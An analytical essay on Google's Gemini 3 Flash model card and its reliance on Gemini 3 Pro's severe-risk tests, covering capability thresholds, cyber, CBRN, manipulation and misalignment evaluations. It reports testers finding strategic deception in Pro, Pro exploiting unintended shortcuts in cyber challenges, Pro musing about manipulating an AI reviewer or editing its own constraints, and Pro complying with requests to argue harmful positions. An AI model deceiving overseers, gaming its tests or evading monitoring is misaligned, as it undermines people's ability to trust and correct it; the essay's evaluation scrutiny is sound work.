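# The Gemini 3 Flash model card and Google's reliance on Gemini 3 Pro safety results

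## What the Gemini 3 Flash model card says

Gemini 3 Flash is a large AI model that Google released on 17 December 2025. It is faster and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a month earlier. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, developed both. Flash takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) puts its price for developers at less than a quarter of Pro's. At launch, Google made Flash the default model in the Gemini app, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash, and began making it the default in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, according to the launch post, *Gemini 3 Flash*.

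Google publishes a model card with each such release: a short public document on a model's design, performance, limits and safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) runs to five pages. A single paragraph near the end, under the label "Frontier Safety Assessment", deals with severe risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or to mount a major cyber attack. The paragraph contains no test result for Flash. Google DeepMind cites its tests of Gemini 3 Pro instead and argues that they suffice. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

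1. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical capability level, the mark at which Google considers that a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
2. Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.
3. So Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to reach any critical capability level.
4. So Google can rely on the Pro results, and Flash is acceptable for deployment.

Google DeepMind supports its claim about Pro with a separate report but gives no figure or reference for its claim that Flash is less capable. The conclusion about Flash is slightly weaker than the finding about Pro, since Pro "did not reach" the levels while Flash is only "unlikely" to. The inference also depends on an unstated assumption that a model that is weaker overall must be too weak in each of the skills that the severe-risk tests measure.

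Most of the wording predates Gemini 3 Flash. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), last updated in June, uses nearly the same sentences to rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closing sentence about deployment is new to the Flash cards, but it is almost identical to the one Google DeepMind used to clear Gemini 3 Pro in November. "Less capable" was therefore stock wording before Google released either Gemini 3 model, though reusing it does not make the argument wrong.

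### The Frontier Safety Framework

The paragraph takes its terms from the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's own rules for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The company published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September 2025, applied when Flash came out.

Its basic unit is the critical capability level (CCL), a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Version 3.0 has CCLs in four risk domains, plus two exploratory ones for misalignment, here meaning the risk that an AI agent will act against its developers' intentions and become hard to control.

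| Domain | Level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result |
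| Machine learning R&D | Acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI development so that progress runs substantially faster than in the past |
| Machine learning R&D | Automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2 | Understand its own situation and evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control; at level 2, even with monitoring of its outputs |

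No benchmark score translates directly into "expected harm at severe scale", so Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a CCL, and specialists interpret the results. Google DeepMind tries to give the model suitable tools and supporting software during these tests so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build on the model.

The evaluations have alert thresholds, set below the CCLs to flag that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. A model that crosses an alert threshold can still be released, but Google DeepMind then has to examine how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Google DeepMind does not mention in the Flash card that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks.

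Release depends on the risk acceptance criteria. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached no CCL, Google DeepMind deems its severe risk acceptable, because the model should not be able to contribute much to a severe-harm scenario. A model that has reached a misuse CCL needs protection for its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), safeguards against misuse, and a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The misalignment CCLs have no acceptance criteria. Google does not need a safety case for Flash because it found that Flash had reached no CCL, and the only severe-risk tests it has published to support that finding are tests of Pro.

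### The re-test rule

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not require full tests for every release. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which contains Pro's results, the company runs early warning evaluations "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". It assesses later versions again if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This requirement ends when Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

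Version 3.0 of the framework has the same rule and adds the reason for it: a material change in a model's abilities may alter the risks or undermine the company's grounds for accepting them. The framework also lets Google DeepMind skip steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. To detect a change, the company uses general capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, which cover coding, reasoning, multilingual ability, efficiency and other areas. It uses the results to decide whether to run early warning evaluations.

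Under the rule, Flash would need the early warning evaluations as a new frontier model, but as a later version of Gemini 3 Pro it would need them only if it had become materially more capable. Google DeepMind does not classify Flash either way in the card, but describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and built on Pro's "reasoning foundation". By contrast, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The natural reading is that Google treats Flash as a descendant of Pro. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind also reserves the term "frontier models" for its most powerful models, which would exclude Flash if it is the weaker of the two.

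Even on that reading, the card's argument does not quite address the rule. The rule depends on whether a version has gained meaningful new capabilities, but Google argues in the card that Flash is less capable than Pro. A model can be less capable overall and still be better at something, and Google reports in its launch post that Flash scored higher than Pro on a benchmark for coding agents.

Google DeepMind has since changed this rule in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A gain in capability now triggers a new assessment only if the company also believes that the gain could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 provides for lightweight early warning evaluations to check whether it could. Version 3.0 has neither the extra condition nor these evaluations.

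### What Google measured on Flash

The card includes results for Flash itself in areas other than severe risk. Google DeepMind benchmarked Flash on reasoning, multimodal tasks, software tool use, languages and long documents, and reports that it significantly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation.

It also ran five automated content-safety tests and gives the change in each score from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

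| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Better direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −3.1% | Lower | Fewer policy violations |
| Multilingual safety | +0.1% ("non-egregious") | Lower | Marginally more violations |
| Image-to-text safety | −2.3% | Lower | Fewer violations |
| Tone of refusals | +3.8% | Higher | Better tone |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4% | Lower | Fewer needless refusals |

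The December card marks improvements in green and regressions in red but doesn't otherwise show whether a higher or lower score is better, so the numbers are easy to misread without the colours. A 3.1% drop in something labelled "safety" looks like bad news, and a 10.4% drop on the last test, described as the "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", looks worse. Other cards explain the direction in words. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind explains that a decrease on the safety tests means a lower rate of violations and that an increase in tone is an improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has the same five rows with the direction printed beside each, and unjustified refusals are labelled "Lower is better".

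According to that key, Flash improved on four tests and got very slightly worse on one. The fall in needless refusals is more reassuring because violations in text and image tasks also fell, so Flash did not get safer simply by declining more requests.

The size of the gain is harder to judge because Google DeepMind gives the scores as absolute percentage changes and omits the levels. A drop of 3.1 points could take a violation rate from 5% to 1.9% or from 40% to 36.9%, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also a weak baseline, at least on the company's June figures, which had it 8.7 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text and 12.9 points worse on images. Google has changed the tests since, so the two sets of figures can't be read as a trend. It reports that staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly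 false positives or not egregious.

Specialists from outside the development team also carried out human red teaming, in which they tried to make Flash misbehave. Google DeepMind reports that Flash's content-safety performance was similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and that testing beyond the company's strict policies found no egregious concerns. Flash also met the child-safety thresholds that Google requires for launch. The card doesn't give those thresholds or the number of testers and prompts.

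None of this bears much on the CCLs. The tests measure how often a model breaks content policies, which forbid such things as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and instructions for real-world harm, while a CCL concerns what a model is able to do. A model that refuses most dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them. The results also compare Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the relevant comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro.

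### What Google left to the Pro card

The Gemini 3 Flash model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for nine entries: architecture, training dataset, data processing, distribution, known limitations, acceptable use, evaluation approach, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. The training dataset entry mistakenly offers more information about the dataset "for Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different product, and then directs readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

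Readers lose little from some of these references, since a usage policy can cover a whole family of models, but others leave real gaps. Google DeepMind describes Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a network that activates only part of itself for each piece of input, but the Flash card doesn't cover how Flash differs from Pro in size or how the company derived one from the other. The main risks listed for Pro are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and possible degradation over long conversations. A faster, cheaper model may not have the same risks, and Google DeepMind offers no evidence in the card that Flash does.

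### What the paragraph leaves open

Google DeepMind does not state in the card whether it ran any severe-risk tests on Flash. The sentence about relying on Pro's results is equally consistent with it having run none and with it having run a few and kept them private. It also does not state what measure "less capable" is based on. The measure could be an average over benchmarks, a set of internal evaluations, or the early warning evaluations themselves. The argument is much stronger if it is the early warning evaluations than if it is a benchmark average.

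Google DeepMind became more explicit in later cards. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026), from March, attributes the claim of lesser capability to "our assessments" but does not publish them. By May, the company had dropped "less capable". *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that the new model excels at agents and coding, and claims only that it has no meaningful new capabilities or material gains "with respect to Frontier Safety" over Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reports extra cyber tests on the Flash model itself, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) follows the same pattern. In August, Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 3.7 Flash in every domain of the framework, and a month later it relied on those results for the next release in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

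## What the Gemini 3 Pro safety tests found

The Flash card's argument starts from Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical capability level (CCL). The November 2025 FSF report gives the evidence. Google DeepMind ran its full suite of early warning evaluations on Pro, brought in outside testers, and then had specialists judge whether the results, with a margin for uncertainty, showed that the model had reached a CCL. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached one, it applies safeguards as though the model might have.

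It is harder to tell how far Pro was from the CCLs, because Google DeepMind does not publish the scores that would trigger its alert thresholds, and the CCL definitions contain no scores. Readers have to estimate the distance using the test results.

| Domain | Main result for Pro | Alert threshold | Visible room below the CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate answers, but little that is new or detailed enough to act on | Not reached | Unclear: a judgement, with no score attached |
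| Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 full attacks | Reached | The least of any domain |
| Harmful manipulation | At most 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief, compared with flashcards | Not reached | Some: results "did not near" the alert threshold |
| Machine learning R&D | Average score of 1.04, where 1 is a human-written solution | Not reached | Considerable: well below even the alert threshold |
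| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational-awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Not stated | Considerable: most challenges unsolved |

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Google DeepMind tested both what Pro knows and whether its answers would help people with low to medium resources more than a web search would. On multiple-choice questions, Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, and did notably better on the benchmark's cloning problems than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous best model. Its score did not change significantly on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. The company treats these scores as a weak signal because an attack requires this kind of knowledge and much more.

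Google DeepMind also asked Pro open-ended questions about a range of threats, equipment and levels of resources. The answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. In the red-teaming exercise, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, compared what they could get from Pro with what is available on the internet alone, and found that Pro mainly saved them time. Its answers on nuclear scenarios were generally accurate and actionable, but they also contained little new information.

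Outside testers reached similar conclusions about chemical and biological risks. They found that Pro might save trained users time, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. The testers for radiological and nuclear risks rated Pro's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

A laboratory trial would be more direct evidence. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario more than internet access alone does. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind took the preliminary results into account but did not publish them.

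Google DeepMind had also changed how it judges CBRN risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time the company could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Version 3 of the framework puts more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability in isolation. Pro falls below the new alert threshold despite beating Deep Think on some biology questions, so its result partly reflects the change in standard. The new standard may be better, since answering questions is a poor proxy for making a weapon. But in *Gemini 3*, a review of Pro's safety documents, the blogger Zvi objects that Google is counting on the model to lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how of laboratory work, and has no good plan for noticing when a model acquires it.

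### Cybersecurity

Google DeepMind measures cyber ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its older set has 50 challenges, each testing a single skill such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in this set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. That suits a search for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can often retry too, but it doesn't measure how reliably Pro solves a challenge. The increase from six solved challenges to 11 also doesn't compare the models under equal conditions, because Google DeepMind allowed Pro more steps and gave it tools that earlier models lacked, including a custom web search. Extra attempts don't explain the gain over the previous generation,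 since Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200.

Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that Pro could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved. Zvi finds the shortcuts more troubling than Google does, because Pro had in effect hacked a test of its hacking ability.

This score took Pro over the alert threshold. The case that it remains below the CCL depends largely on 13 newer challenges, each of which simulates a whole attack. A model might have to scout the target, exploit a weakness, map the network and then exploit a second weakness. Pro completed none of the 13. Whole attacks are much closer to what the CCL describes than isolated skills are, but Google DeepMind calls the results preliminary. It also does not report how far Pro got, and a model that fails at the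 last stage gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Outside testers also found that Pro struggled more with hard tasks, though it was faster than people at some well-defined ones. Zvi complains that Google dismissed a high score on the old test by pointing to a new one it has not shown, and he believes Pro probably gives attackers substantial help.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, says that if a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of testing will reach the CCL. The company calls this gap a "safety buffer". Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so it no longer had that buffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable still in cybersecurity, but Google DeepMind judged that it fell short of the CCL. If that judgement is right,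 Gemini 3 Pro was at least some distance below the CCL.

Google DeepMind kept safeguards against cyber misuse in place for Pro and believes they substantially reduce the risk. It has not published its test results for those safeguards.

### Harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind tested whether Pro can change people's minds by recruiting 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to argue for a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers recorded how much people's opinions changed, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

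On the measure where Pro did best, the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times as high as with flashcards. Google DeepMind does not give the underlying rates, and Zvi points out that the ratio is hard to interpret without them. It could mean a rise from 1% of people to about 3.5%, or from 50% to about 78%.

Google found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post for the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that the study had too few participants to detect one. The average odds of belief change were roughly twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro, but some error bars spanned almost the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is the most likely explanation. Their objection undermines the claim that Gemini 3 Pro is no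 more persuasive than its predecessor, but it doesn't show that the model came close to the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind separately measured propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told simply to help a user reach a decision. Google DeepMind gives no rates, and Zvi suspects that it withheld them because they look bad.

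Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But when Kowal and colleagues told Pro to persuade someone of a plainly harmful position, it complied about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35% of the time. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may refuse one kind of request and accept another, but Google DeepMind does not describe the outside testers' prompts in enough detail to check.

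### Machine learning research

To test Pro on AI research, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access and ran Pro 24 times on each of the other five, for up to two hours per run. From those runs, it estimated how well Pro would do with 16 attempts, or 32 hours in all. For most tasks, the estimate was for the best score of the 16 attempts.

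Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its average was 1.04, level with the human-written reference solutions, a figure Google DeepMind gave only in the later card. The company describes Pro as substantially below the alert threshold but doesn't say where the threshold is. According to the later card, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on hard problems, and was also below the threshold. Unless Google DeepMind moved the threshold in between, Pro was more than 0.23 below it.

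The benchmark's tasks are short and well defined, far narrower than the work of a whole team that the automation CCL describes, so matching a human solution on them is well short of automating research. Such a narrow benchmark also offers limited reassurance. Google DeepMind reasons that Pro is unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low", but a score equal to the human reference is not obviously low. Still, Zvi accepts the verdict in this domain. Outside testers found that Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently manage complex, multi-step sabotage.

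### Misalignment and deception

The misalignment tests measure the two abilities named in the CCLs: a model's understanding of its own situation (situational awareness) and its ability to evade oversight (stealth). In one stealth challenge, Google DeepMind has the model work as a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, provided it learns when a separate system checks. In one situational-awareness challenge, a setting caps the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the cap and edits the setting.

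Pro solved few of these challenges and performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models. That leaves a wide margin below the alert threshold, but the margin can shrink quickly. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind still placed that model below the alert threshold.

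Outside testers found that Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind does not describe the circumstances or say how often the deception occurred. It accepts that users could encounter such behaviour on rare occasions when Pro works as an agent, but considers severe harm very unlikely because Pro is poor at stealth and situational awareness. Zvi agrees that Pro is not a catastrophic risk but doubts this reasoning, since a highly capable and badly misaligned model could be dangerous without either ability. In later work, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind researchers gave Pro and other Gemini models realistic coding tasks with chances to sabotage safeguards, and saw no scheming unless they prompted for it.

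### Awareness of being tested

Test results are less informative if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Google DeepMind found transcripts in which Pro showed clear awareness of being in an artificial environment. In one, Pro reasoned that its task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints". In another, it raised the possibility that the reviewer was a language model it could manipulate.

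Google looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid appearing dangerous, and found none. It ran automated checks in every domain but reports reading transcripts by hand for this purpose only in machine learning research and misalignment. For cybersecurity, where Pro had the smallest safety margin, it reports only the automated checks.

This kind of search depends on the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Pro's transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the final output, but Zvi notes that legible reasoning is not necessarily faithful. Pro also mistakes real situations for tests. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Pro dismissing a genuine piece of writing as fiction, partly because it treated the current date as being in the future. A remark about being in a test is therefore weak evidence that Pro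 can tell tests from real use.

### The unnamed outside testers

Google DeepMind refers to its outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", without saying who they were or how many there were, and it did not publish their reports. Google has named some of them elsewhere. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), the launch post for Pro, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others provided independent assessments. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode again in December.

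Neither post identifies which tester assessed which domain. Readers can't tell who found the strategic deception or who rated the nuclear risk moderate, so they can't ask those testers whether Google DeepMind summarised their work fairly.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares release documents from four developers. Samadi finds that Google's documents, read together, make a serious case, but that they treat residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, in less depth than Meta's. Zvi calls the FSF report "highly frustrating to read" and objects mostly to what Google left out, but he does not believe that Gemini 3 has a frontier safety problem.

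### Results from an earlier version of Pro

Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN suite, the misalignment challenges and all the outside tests on what it calls a "similar earlier version" of Pro, which Google never released. The published figures for cybersecurity, manipulation and RE-Bench, and the multiple-choice scores in biology and chemistry, are for the final version.

Google applied the earlier results to the final version because its general capability evaluations showed no material change between the two versions. It also ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version and found no reason to repeat the full set. It reports no extra misalignment tests and "expected performance to be similar".

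Applying results from the earlier version of Pro to the final version is reasonable, especially with the extra CBRN tests, although Google DeepMind published neither the comparison between them nor an account of what had changed. For Flash, Google DeepMind therefore has to make two inferences in CBRN and misalignment, first from the earlier Pro to the final Pro and then from the final Pro to Flash. In cybersecurity it needs only the second inference, but that is the domain where Pro had already crossed the alert threshold.

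## Whether Pro's results can stand in for Flash

Google's case for applying Pro's results to Flash depends on the claim that Flash is less capable. Flash did perform worse overall, but only slightly. It did better than Pro at writing code as an agent, a skill relevant to cybersecurity, the one domain where Pro had already crossed the alert threshold.

### The two models compared

Pro leads on most of the tests in Google's launch comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Google DeepMind reports 37.5% for Pro, and Google reports 33.7% for Flash. But Flash leads 78% to 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Google advertised this lead in its launch post for developers, where Kilpatrick describes Flash as "outperforming 3 Pro's agentic coding skill", meaning its ability to work through a programming task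 by itself with software tools. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* reports that Flash also beat Pro on Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, two tests of multi-step work with tools.

The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs and collects benchmark results, also gives the two models almost equal scores. In Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*, Pro scores 153 and Flash 152 on an index that combines many benchmarks. When Flash came out, it ranked fourth of the 152 models Epoch was tracking.

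| Test | What it covers | Flash | Pro | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | Very hard academic questions | 33.7% | 37.5% | Google |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90.4% | 91.9% | Google |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 89% | 93% | Epoch AI |
| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning about images and text | 81.2% | 81.0% | Google |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 78% | 76.2% | Google |
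| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 75% | 73% | Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 34% | 31% | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 96% | 91% | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 152 | 153 | Epoch AI |

Most of these gaps are too small to support strong conclusions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so Flash's lead in Google's figures comes to nine tasks. Epoch's scores on that test are about three points below Google's for both models, which is more than the gap between the models, though Flash leads in both sets of scores. Pro leads by one point on Epoch's index, but that difference is no more reliable.

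### Overall capability and dangerous capability

Google sets CCLs separately for each domain, so an overall ranking of Pro and Flash would show whether Pro's results can stand in for Flash's only if the two models ranked in the same order in every domain. The published scores suggest that the order differs in some domains.

Google's conclusion could still be right even if Flash is stronger than Pro in some domains, as long as its lead in each is smaller than Pro's distance from the CCL. In machine learning research that distance was probably large, so a model slightly better at coding than Pro would very likely have stayed below the CCL too. Nobody outside Google knows the distance in cybersecurity, so outsiders can't tell how large a lead would bring Flash to the CCL.

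The ranking is more useful for CBRN risks. Google's CBRN tests depend heavily on scientific knowledge, and Flash's lower scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond suggest that it has slightly less of that knowledge than Pro. The benchmarks above offer little evidence either way about manipulation and misalignment, because they measure nothing close to what Google tests in those areas.

Google's own results show that the most capable system overall need not be the most capable at cyber attacks. In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber ability with and without its Deep Think mode. A month later, it described 3.1 Pro with Deep Think as its most generally capable model. Yet in the cyber tests, Deep Think showed no sign of higher capability even with a lot of computation, and it did considerably worse once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running it. These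 are two modes of one model, so the case is not a close match for Flash and Pro.

Google can reasonably reply that the gaps between Flash and Pro are small, whichever model is ahead. Google built Flash on Pro, so Flash is unlikely to have dangerous knowledge that Pro lacks. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, which is very different from breaking into a defended network. Pro failed all 13 simulated full attacks, and Flash's two-point lead in bug fixing is no reason to expect that it would have completed one.

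This makes it likely that Flash was below the cyber CCL, but a test was still needed. Fixing a bug and exploiting one both require a model to read unfamiliar code, find the flaw and keep using tools over many steps. Further training can also improve these skills without adding any knowledge, which would fit Flash's pattern of scores. Google already had a set of cyber challenges and could have run them on Flash to find out directly whether it reached the CCL.

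### A hypothetical example of cost

Flash's low price also complicates the claim that it is less capable. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, calculated in *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) that Flash cost a quarter as much as Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and an eighth as much for longer prompts. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make at least four times as many attempts with Flash, if each attempt used the same number of tokens.

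As a made-up example, suppose Pro succeeds at some step of an attack in 1% of attempts and Flash in 0.5%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Comparison | Pro (1% per attempt) | Flash (0.5% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts | 75 attempts: 53% | 75 attempts: 31% |
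| Same money | 75 attempts: 53% | 300 attempts: 78% |

Flash would look clearly weaker than Pro in this example if it also got the 75 attempts per cyber challenge that Google DeepMind allowed Pro, but it would be the better tool for an attacker on a limited budget. At these prices, Flash is the better choice for the same money whenever its success rate is more than about a quarter of Pro's.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Flash used twice as many tokens per attempt, the same money would buy 150 attempts, and its chance of success would fall to 53%, the same as Pro's. Google notes that Flash may think for longer on complex tasks, so this could happen. The assumption that attempts are independent matters even more. If Flash lacks a skill that the step requires, it will fail every time, and 300 attempts will be no better than one. The attacker must also be able to tolerate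 failures, which may alert the target or get an account banned.

So the example shows that a model with a lower success rate can still be more useful to an attacker, which the claim of lesser capability does not rule out. It doesn't show that Flash was more dangerous than Pro. Two months later, Google DeepMind accepted that cost matters when it adjusted the Deep Think results for it. Kilpatrick also says that Flash came with higher rate limits than Pro, so developers could send it more requests in a given time.

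### Propensity and safeguards

A model's capability doesn't determine its propensities or how well its safeguards work. A weaker model may deceive users more often than a stronger one, or be easier to jailbreak.

Differences in behavior between Flash and Pro don't matter for most of Google's argument, since the framework accepts a model that is too weak to reach the CBRN and cyber CCLs however it behaves. They matter more for deception, where Google's reassurance about Pro was that it is poor at stealth and situational awareness. Flash may well be no better at either, but it could still deceive users more or less often than Pro does.

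Behaviour can vary a great deal even within one model, as Kowal and colleagues found when they compared Pro's low and high reasoning settings. According to Willison, Flash launched with four reasoning settings (minimal, low, medium and high), while Pro had only low and high. Google's tests of Pro therefore could not have covered the minimal setting.

No study at hand ran 3 Flash and 3 Pro through the same tests of propensity or safeguards. The nearest comparison is between two later models. Princeton University's *Provider: Google*, a leaderboard for AI agents, scores accuracy and safety separately. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash (82.1% to 80.8%), but Flash scored higher for safety (0.99 to 0.97). On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, Flash was more accurate (79.2% to 76.2%), and both models scored 1.00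 for safety. Although the differences are slight and neither test involves anyone trying to misuse the model, the more accurate model was not the safer one on either test.

Google's content-safety results can also change without a material change in the capabilities it reports. In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no material gain over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains, but in the same model card its score for policy violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points worse. Google DeepMind found this by testing the new model. It also tested Gemini 3 Flash for content safety in December, so it did not rely on Pro's results for ordinary content safety.

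The Gemini 3 Flash model card relied on the Pro card for safeguards against severe misuse. It did not state whether Flash has the same protections against cyber misuse or how well they work on it. Google has since treated such protections as something to work on for each model. Google DeepMind strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash to make it harder to jailbreak, and updated them again for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The framework does not require safeguards for a model below every CCL, but Google kept its cyber safeguards in place for Pro, and the same caution would apply to a model of similar ability.

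### How Google justified its later models

Seven later model cards in the Gemini 3 series show how Google's reasoning developed. One of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), covers a line of models that is smaller and cheaper than Flash.

| Model | Results Google relies on | Ground for the conclusion | Severe-risk tests reported on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3 Pro | "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro" | None |
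| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Its own | "a full evaluation" | All domains |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March) | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | "less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro" | None |
| 3.5 Flash (May) | 3.1 Pro | No "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | Cyber |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July) | 3.1 Pro | Same as 3.5 Flash | None |
| 3.6 Flash (July) | 3.1 Pro | Same as 3.5 Flash | Cyber |
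| 3.7 Flash (August) | Its own | Evaluation under the April 2026 framework | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash (September) | 3.7 Flash | Same as 3.5 Flash | None |

Google DeepMind's argument improved in May, when it changed its claim from "less capable" to no material gain. It now addressed severe risks directly and applied the same test it uses to decide when to reassess a model. Google also compared each new model with one it had fully tested, so small gains could not build up unnoticed along a chain of untested models.

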